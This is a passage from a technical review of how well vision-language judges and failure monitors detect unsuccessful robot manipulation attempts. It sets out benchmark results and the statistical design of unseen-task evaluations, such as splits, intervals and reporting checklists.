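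Each of 13 models received the instruction and the recording, and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. Models that accept video got the whole clip, and the others got 32 evenly spaced frames. Two sources have only images from the start and end. Navasardyan and colleagues used the prompt and recommended settings from a model's developers where these had been published.

Six of the models are general-purpose and two are designed for robot work in general. The other five are failure detectors: Guardian, RoboReward, ViFailback, FailSense and RoboFAC. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained RoboFAC only on simulated videos.

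The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. The average covers 13 of the 14 sources, because the other contains only failures. The remaining columns show three of the sources: altered recordings of household demonstrations from BridgeData V2, real-robot videos from RoboFAC, and assembly work.

| Model | Type | Average | BridgeData V2 | RoboFAC | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 77 | 79 | 90 | 60 |
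| Gemma-4-31B | General | 75 | 71 | 95 | 58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 69 | 63 | 90 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | General | 69 | 57 | 85 | 54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 65 | 55 | 83 | 53 |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 63 | 85 | 70 | 53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detector | 62 | 52 | 82 | 50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 61 | 70 | 58 | 49 |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure detector | 59 | 50 | 83 | 50 |
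| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot work | 54 | 52 | 57 | 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 53 | 46 | 50 | 51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detector | 51 | 51 | 53 | 50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure detector | 50 | 64 | 43 | 49 |

Natural failures may be somewhat harder to judge. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 74% on the eight sources of natural failures and about 80% on four with staged ones, but its scores on those four ranged from 67% to 90%, and the sources also differ in their robots, tasks and cameras. Staged failures can be hard too. On the source that contains only failures, all staged, Gemini 3 Flash caught 40% and RoboReward caught none.

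### The home advantage

A failure detector might be weak simply because it was fine-tuned from a weak model. To check this, Navasardyan and colleagues tested each detector's general-purpose base model with the same prompt and settings.

| Failure detector | Average | Base model | Base model's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 62.7 | InternVL3-8B | 62.9 | −0.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | 61.9 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.5 | −5.7 |
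| ViFailback-8B | 58.7 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.5 | −8.8 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 51.4 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.5 | −4.0 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 50.3 | PaliGemma2-3B | 50.6 | −0.3 |

All five scored below their base models, though Guardian and FailSense came so close that these are effectively ties.

Guardian nearly tied with its base model overall because it did much better on data from its own researchers but slightly worse on average elsewhere. On the altered BridgeData V2 recordings (bdv2fail in the study), a benchmark released with Guardian, it scored 85%, higher than any other model and 29 points above its base model. It also beat its base model by 16 points on UR5 recordings from the same researchers. On the other 11 sources, it averaged 60%, compared with 64% for its base model.

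The bdv2fail attempts involve tasks or surroundings withheld from Guardian's training, but the researchers created the failures in the same way as those in the training data. They took successful attempts and either changed the instruction so that it no longer matched the images or replaced the final image with the first one. A judge can learn to spot such mismatches without getting better at recognising a slipped grasp. The format may also have helped, because Guardian trained on only start and end images, and bdv2fail and the UR5 set are the only two sources limited to those.

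RoboReward's advantage over its base model on Lee and colleagues' own benchmark depends on the metric. Its scores there were off by an average of 0.67 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.89 for the base model, and it ranked first of 22 models. Navasardyan and colleagues drew attempts from the same benchmark, leaving out those with a true score of 4 because they were nearly complete. When asked only to judge success or failure, RoboReward and its base model both scored 71%.

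### A judge that nearly always answers "failure"

RoboFAC-7B scored only 53% on recordings from its own dataset, so a change of dataset can't explain its poor result. It labelled all 30 failures correctly but also mislabelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

Its published accuracy on the full real-robot set was 80.6%. That set contains 960 failures and 244 successes, so a model that always answered "failure" would score 79.7%. Navasardyan and colleagues applied the error rates from their own test to the original mix:

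(960 × 30/30 + 244 × 2/30) / 1,204 = 81.1%

This almost matches the published figure, so the model probably behaved the same way in both tests. ViFailback's test set has the same weakness, because a model that always answered "failure" would score 89%.

The prompt and settings don't seem to be the main problem, because RoboFAC's base model scored 68% on the 60 recordings with the same ones. The training data is a more likely cause, since Ye and colleagues' simulated recordings include 8,960 failures and only 1,160 successes. Their question templates for detecting failures also ask whether the robot completed "the task" without naming it, which does little to train the model to compare the instruction with the outcome. The move from simulated to real video may have added to the problem, but nobody has tested these causes separately.

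RoboFAC can still help correct a robot. With its advice, an SO-100 arm succeeded on 61% of trials within five attempts, compared with 48% without advice. But Ye and colleagues requested the advice at a fixed point in each attempt, so the result doesn't depend on the model's ability to detect a failure.

### Movement is easier to see than contact

No model scored above 60% on the assembly recordings, in which people operated a Franka arm to put parts together and take them apart on a standard task board. Because there were only 124 attempts, the 95% interval around Gemini 3 Flash's 60% extends almost to chance.

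Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that judges can detect movement but not contact. If a robot moves the wrong cup, much of the picture changes, but only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully in its hole or a gripper has closed on anything. In one UR5 recording, grapes appear to be in the gripper from one camera angle, while two other views show them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered that the grasp had succeeded.

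When the evidence was unclear, Gemma tended to label the attempt a success. In another recording, an apple falls from the gripper and never reaches the bowl, but Gemma's written reasoning describes it as clearly visible in the bowl. Gemma also wrote more when it was wrong, averaging 1,868 characters compared with 1,464 when it was right. Hard cases may prompt longer reasoning, so the difference in length doesn't establish whether extra reasoning helps.

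The contact explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is informal. Navasardyan and colleagues read a small share of the errors, mostly Gemma's, without a fixed procedure. Assembly may also be hard because the parts are small or because the judge doesn't know how they fit together. A stronger test, which they plan to do next, would label every failure by the evidence needed to recognise it, then compare the types within each source.

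### Cropping the picture

Cropping the video might help when the detail that decides the outcome is small. Navasardyan and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini 3 Flash the instruction and four frames from each attempt and having it draw a box around the area that would show whether the robot had succeeded. Gemini then judged the attempt from video cropped to that box. They did not crop video from moving cameras, such as those on the wrist.

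With cropping, average balanced accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.7%. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The largest gain was in SimplerEnv, where accuracy rose from 69% to 80%, but accuracy fell by more than 3 points on two sources. On assembly, it rose only from 57% to 59%.

With Gemma as the judge, blacking out everything outside the box worked almost as well as cropping, and enlarging the crop didn't help further. This suggests that cropping helps mainly by removing distractions. In these reruns, Gemma scored 61% on assembly with the full image and 65% with the blackout, so 60% isn't a hard limit.

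### Newer judges have the same problem

Gemini 3 Flash is no longer among the strongest models, but newer ones also struggle with unfamiliar recordings. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) fine-tuned a judge on 52,598 recordings and tested it on 268 attempts by a familiar type of arm, the SO-101. Two of the eight tasks, covering 80 of those attempts, were absent from the judge's robot training. The judge was also tested on 459 attempts from combinations of lab, robot and camera that were new to it. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

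| Judge | Images from main camera | SO-101, all tasks | SO-101, two withheld tasks | Unseen labs and robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 78.2 |
| RoboJev's base model | 10 | 88.1 | 91.3 | 79.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3 | 96.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8 | 96.3 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9 | 92.5 | 73.9 |

RoboJev's fine-tuning added 7 points on the SO-101 as a whole, but only about 1 point, or one attempt in 80, on the two withheld tasks. On unseen labs and robots, RoboJev scored 1 point below its base model. It also scored 17 points lower there than on the SO-101, probably partly because the unseen set is harder. GPT-6 Astra, which wasn't fine-tuned for this test, dropped by more than 15 points.

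RoboJev's probabilities were also less reliable on the unseen set, where they differed from the actual success rates by an average of 15 percentage points, compared with 3 on the SO-101. On the unseen set, they were often too low. Chen suggests using labelled attempts from the new setting to choose a threshold.

The selection of attempts also matters. Both studies use recordings from ArmnetBench, a set of policy trials on SO-101 arms, but the best judge in FailBench scored only 78% on them. Newer models may explain part of the difference. However, Chen's set mixes seven policies, whereas Navasardyan and colleagues used attempts by a single policy and balanced successes and failures within each task, so a judge could gain little by recognising the task or the policy.

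Specialised training can sometimes improve transfer. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Observer to Active Critic*, trained a model called PRIMO R1 to estimate how much of a task a robot has completed, from 0 to 100. It first learned from worked examples, then by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each estimate of

1 − |estimate − true progress| / 100

The researchers then tested the model on RoboFail, a failure benchmark it had not trained on. Its accuracy was 67%, the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash's, compared with 58% for the base model. Training on worked examples alone lowered the base model's accuracy to 51%, while reinforcement learning alone raised it to 63%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the examples taught the model to copy a style of answer, whereas reinforcement learning encouraged it to reason about what it saw.

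The 67% isn't comparable with the 86% that *Guardian* reports for judging completed steps on RoboFail, because the two tests evidently use different questions or images. GPT-4o scored 63% in PRIMO R1's test and 80% in Guardian's.

### Unclear outcomes and unfinished attempts

FailBench probably makes judging look easier than it is in practice, because it leaves out many attempts that were nearly or partly successful. Chen had one person label 200 videos shared by robot hobbyists and researchers, and the outcome was unclear in 65 of them. RoboJev judged 93% of the other 135 correctly, but a judge that must answer yes or no will also give a verdict on the unclear ones.

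All the robots in FailBench are arms with two-fingered grippers working on a tabletop, so the scores may not apply to humanoids, mobile robots or more complex hands. The judges used only images and instructions, although four of the sources also recorded force or sound, which might reveal contact that a camera can't see.

FailBench's largest limitation for failure monitoring is that it contains only finished attempts. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) adapted a vision-language model to work during execution, using the instruction and the latest eight sets of camera images. Each check takes about 0.2 seconds. When a real pair of robot arms packed reels, the system caught 15 of 18 failures and triggered no unnecessary recoveries in 40 trials.

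All four of RoboMonitor's test tasks were in its labelled training data, so the results don't measure transfer to new tasks. On a separate set of recordings, RoboMonitor's area under the precision-recall curve for failures was 46% after training on 52 labelled attempts and 72% after training on 100. Gemini Robotics-ER 2, which received a few labelled examples but no extra training, reached 33%.

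## How many tasks and trials does a convincing test need?

Researchers test monitors on unseen tasks to predict how well they will do on tasks nobody has tried yet. For that purpose, the number of unseen tasks usually matters more than the number of rollouts. A thousand rollouts of three tasks can measure a monitor's accuracy on those three very precisely, but three tasks are a small sample for predicting its accuracy on others.

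### Why extra rollouts stop helping

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through the same problem for language models, where asking one question many times is like attempting one task many times. For a monitor's average score over *T* unseen tasks with *n* rollouts each, the squared standard error is

(*b*² + *w*² / *n*) / *T*

Here *b* is the standard deviation of the monitor's true score from task to task, and *w*² / *n* is the variance that chance adds to the score on one task. Running more rollouts per task reduces only *w*² / *n*, while testing on more tasks reduces the whole expression.

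The table assumes that the true ROC-AUC varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that chance adds noise with a standard deviation of 7 points when a task has 60 rollouts, half of them failures. With these values, the average over three tasks would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, close to what *SAFE* found on its real robot.

| Unseen tasks | Rollouts per task | Total rollouts | Standard error | 95% interval |
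|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 180 | 6.1 | ±26 |
| 3 | 333 | 1,000 | 4.9 | ±21 |
| 9 | 20 | 180 | 4.8 | ±11 |
| 18 | 10 | 180 | 4.5 | ±9 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.1 | ±4 |

Spreading 180 rollouts over nine tasks gives about the same standard error as 1,000 rollouts of three tasks. But the confidence interval with nine tasks is about half as wide, because researchers must estimate the variation between tasks from the task scores, and three scores give a poor estimate.

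Rollouts can be spread too thinly, though. If a policy succeeds on 85% of attempts, about one task in five will have no failures among its ten rollouts, and ROC-AUC can't be calculated without failures.

False-alarm rates have the same problem, since successes on one task tend to trigger alarms together. *GYROval* (2026), a study of values in language models, quotes a formula from survey statistics for how much this inflates the variance:

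1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)

If the correlation *ρ* between rollouts of the same task is 0.2, then with 30 successes on each of three tasks, the variance of the estimate is 6.8 times what it would be for independent rollouts. The 90 successes then carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. On a real reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

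One remedy is to bootstrap whole tasks, which means repeatedly drawing tasks at random, with all their rollouts, and recalculating the score each time. The library *evalci* (2026) does this for language models. *ChunkTrust* (2026) applies it to a robot policy and reports a gain of 6.8 points in success rate across 50 simulated tasks, with an interval from 3.75 to 9.95.

Resampling three tasks with replacement gives only ten different combinations. Standard errors corrected for grouping also tend to be too small when there are few groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory where each job starts from whatever state the last one left, gives a similar warning. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on small tests of language models, a Bayesian model that includes the groups works better with small samples. Such a model still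 can't provide information about tasks that weren't run.

Some published intervals cover only the tasks that were tested, which suits a robot with a fixed job. *Evo-DexBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, treats its tasks as fixed, so its standard errors describe how much the results would vary if someone reran those same tasks. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that for a single task with a success rate near 50%, ten attempts leave an uncertainty of about ±30 points and 100 attempts about ±10.

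### How much depends on the split

On the Franka arm in *SAFE*, SAFE-MLP averaged 64.2% on unseen tasks, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points over five splits. That gives a standard error of 2.6 points and a rough 95% interval from 57% to 71%, so the monitor could be barely useful or fairly good.

Even this interval is uncertain, because the splits aren't independent. There are 286 ways to withhold three of 13 tasks. Two random splits have at least one withheld task in common 58% of the time, and their monitors always share at least seven of their ten training tasks. Five random splits would also leave an average of three or four tasks that were never withheld. Running all 286 would remove the variation from choosing splits at random, but the result would still describe only 13 tasks that one team chose.

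The Mahalanobis monitor's score in SimplerEnv is far less certain. It averaged 52.8% on unseen tasks with a standard deviation of 32 points over three splits, and the same calculation gives an interval wider than the full scale from 0 to 100%. At least one split must have scored below 35%, so the monitor usually ranked successes there as more suspicious than failures. Each split withheld one task per robot, with 100 rollouts. Chance in those rollouts would explain perhaps 5 points of the spread, so most of it probably comes from the choice of task. One or two awkward tasks could explain the monitor's apparent loss of 36 points.

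Comparing two monitors is easier if they are tested on the same splits, because a hard set of tasks will probably lower both scores. SAFE-MLP beat the Euclidean monitor by 3.9 points on the Franka's unseen tasks. If their scores were correlated at 0.5 across the five splits, the interval around that lead would be ±6.7 points, and the lead could easily be luck. At a correlation of 0.9, the interval would be ±3.2 points, and the lead would probably be real. Miller recommends publishing the score differences, which would show whether this lead could be luck.

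### Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity

The usual generalisation gap compares scores on two different sets of tasks, so it also includes any difference in difficulty. If the unseen tasks are easier, that difference can hide a real loss in performance, and if they are harder, a monitor can seem to generalise badly when it would have scored poorly on those tasks even if it had been trained on them.

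*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for machine-learning models under new conditions, illustrates this with photos of wheat fields. A model trained on European fields may do worse on North American ones because those fields look unfamiliar or because their wheat is harder to pick out. To isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, researchers can keep the test data fixed and change only the training data.

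Researchers can use a crossed design, scoring every task twice, once with a monitor trained on other rollouts of that task and once with a monitor trained only on other tasks. Suppose they have 100 rollouts of each of four tasks and reserve 40 of each for testing. One monitor trains on 45 rollouts of every task, 180 in total. Four other monitors each leave out one task and train on 60 rollouts of each of the remaining three, also 180 in total. The totals should match because a monitor with less training data could do worse for that reason alone.

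The table gives invented ROC-AUC scores in per cent. The last column is the gap from an ordinary test that withholds only the task in that row. This gap is the average score on the other three tasks minus the score on the withheld task, assuming the other three keep their scores from the first column.

| Task | Monitor trained on it | Monitor that never saw it | Loss | Ordinary gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
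| Place the lid | 90 | 80 | 10 | −6 |
| Close the drawer | 85 | 79 | 6 | −3 |
| Set the cup upright | 75 | 60 | 15 | 19 |
| Unfold the cloth | 62 | 53 | 9 | 30 |
| Average | 78 | 68 | 10 | 10 |

The monitor loses almost the same amount on the lid task as on the cloth task. Yet in an ordinary test, it would appear to improve on unseen tasks if the researchers withheld the lid task, and to lose 30 points if they withheld the cloth task.

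Withholding each task in turn cancels the differences in difficulty, so both methods give an average loss of 10 points. But the ordinary gaps vary so much that a rough 95% interval around their average is ±28 points, compared with ±6 for the crossed design. The crossed design uses the same 400 rollouts and needs only one extra monitor, which is quick to train if the network is small.

A drawback of this matching is that the monitor trained on all four tasks has fewer rollouts of each, which may lower its scores and make the drop on unseen tasks look smaller. *WILDS* notes a related problem, that a model trained on a mixture has to fit both old and new conditions at once. Training a separate monitor for each task on the same total number of rollouts would avoid this, but it requires more rollouts per task.

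*SAFE* nearly has the data for a crossed comparison, because most of its 13 Franka tasks were probably withheld in one split and used for training in another. Separate scores for each task would let other researchers compare results on the same task when it was withheld and when it was used for training, but the published scores are averages over tasks.

### Withholding one task, several or a whole skill

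The choice of split determines what the unseen-task score estimates. The table compares three schemes for a set of 13 tasks.

| What researchers withhold | What the score estimates | Monitors to train | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | Performance on one more task after training on all the others | 13 | Similar tasks remain in training |
| Several tasks at a time | Performance after training on a narrower range, and whether one threshold suits several new tasks | 5 to withhold each task once, 286 for every group of three | The result depends on how the tasks are grouped |
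| Every task that uses a skill | Performance on a kind of movement absent from training | One per skill | There are few skills, and some include only a few tasks |

Withholding one task at a time makes the most of scarce data, but the test can be too easy. Two of the Franka tasks in *SAFE* are placing a lid on a pot and moving the lid from the pot to the table. If researchers withhold one, the monitor still trains on the other. Withholding three random tasks barely helps, because when a split withholds at least one of the lid tasks, the other stays in training 91% of the time. It is better to group closely related tasks and withhold the whole group.

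Repeating a split with new random seeds doesn't add tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues ran their real-robot test 40 times, withholding each of eight tasks in turn and using five seeds per task. VLA-TUG's early-detection area averaged 25.8%, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points. If the 40 runs were independent, the interval around that average would be about ±4 points, and the monitor would be clearly above the 20% that random alarms can reach. If nearly all the variation comes from the tasks, the interval is about ±10 points, and the monitor might be no better than chance. Scores for each task would show which case is closer to the truth.

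Withholding whole skills is a harder test and gives a more meaningful spread, because each run has different unseen tasks. For VLA-TUG's average of 39.0% on new skills, the eight runs give an interval of about ±6. But this requires a large collection of tasks. On the Franka, withholding every task that moves an object to a particular place would remove eight of the 13 tasks and leave very little to train on.

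### What 19 attempts can establish

Real-robot tests are often so small that even the score on a single task is uncertain. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, a robot had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. It failed 11 of 19 trials. The best monitor had a ROC-AUC of 84%, with a 95% interval from 64% to 100%, so it could be anything from mediocre to perfect.

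The 11 failures and eight successes form only 88 pairs of a failure and a success. Each success appears in 11 of those pairs, so one unusual success could change the score by up to 12.5 points. The monitor caught eight of the 11 failures and raised a false alarm in one of the eight successes. The exact 95% intervals are 39% to 94% for the share of failures caught and less than 1% to 53% for the false alarm rate.

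The 84% is also the highest of several scores. The researchers fixed all the monitors before training any, so they could not adjust one to suit the results, but picking the best score afterwards still favours a lucky one. The other three monitors listed for this task scored between 68% and 74%, with intervals that included chance. On a second task, stacking cups, a different version scored highest, at 70%, and its interval also included chance.

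The attempts may not be independent. All 14 failures on the cup task came from one arrangement of the objects, so a monitor could have scored well by recognising that arrangement. The top-ranked monitor detected all six failures involving the second cup but missed all four involving the first.

The researchers blame the short recordings, which end about two seconds after a failure begins, rather than the number of attempts. When they retrained the monitors on 6, 10 or 14 attempts, the scores didn't rise as attempts were added. That argument is reasonable for how well the monitors can learn, but more attempts would still make their scores more certain. With a ROC-AUC near 84%, about 30 failures and 30 successes would narrow the interval to ±10 points, and about 120 of each would narrow it to ±5. *SAFE* collected 30 of each for every Franka task.

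None of this would show how well the monitor works on another task. The researchers scored each attempt with a monitor trained on the other attempts at the same task, which makes good use of scarce data but tests the monitor only on tasks it was trained on.

### Keeping the unseen tasks unseen

A score on unseen tasks is too high if researchers used those tasks to choose the monitor's settings. If they try 12 equally good versions and chance moves each score independently by about 3 points, the highest-scoring version will look about 5 points better than it is. Podolinsky and colleagues avoided this by choosing the settings of competing monitors on validation rollouts from seen tasks.

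Settings that work best on familiar tasks may not transfer best to unfamiliar ones. *WILDS* chooses settings using unfamiliar conditions that differ from both the training and the test conditions. With 13 tasks, researchers could use eight for training, two for choosing settings and three for the final test. This three-way split leaves fewer tasks for training, so it is more practical with a large collection of tasks.

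The same rule applies to alarm thresholds and to any rescaling or compression of the features, which can leak information if computed using test rollouts.

Training and test tasks can share objects and scenes even when their instructions differ. In *SAFE*, one Franka task is to put a ball in a bowl, and another is to put both a carrot and the ball in the bowl. This overlap can be acceptable, because a household robot will often handle familiar objects in new tasks. But a good score is then evidence only that the monitor works on new instructions with familiar objects. To support a broader claim, researchers should hold out tasks that share an object or scene as a group.

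### What a report should state

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends stating the number of trials as well as the percentage, because the same percentage can support very different conclusions. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, found that only 70 of 113 papers stated how many real trials their main result was based on, and fewer stated how many unseen objects they had tested.

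A report on a failure monitor should state:

- the number of unseen tasks, with the number of failures and successes for each
- which tasks each split withheld, why, and which objects and scenes also appeared in training
- whether the policy had trained on the unseen tasks
- the score on each unseen task, next to the score of a monitor that trained on that task with the same amount of data
- an interval for the average loss, and whether it reflects variation between tasks, rollouts or random seeds
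- how many versions of the monitor the researchers tried, and which rollouts they used to choose the settings and the alarm threshold
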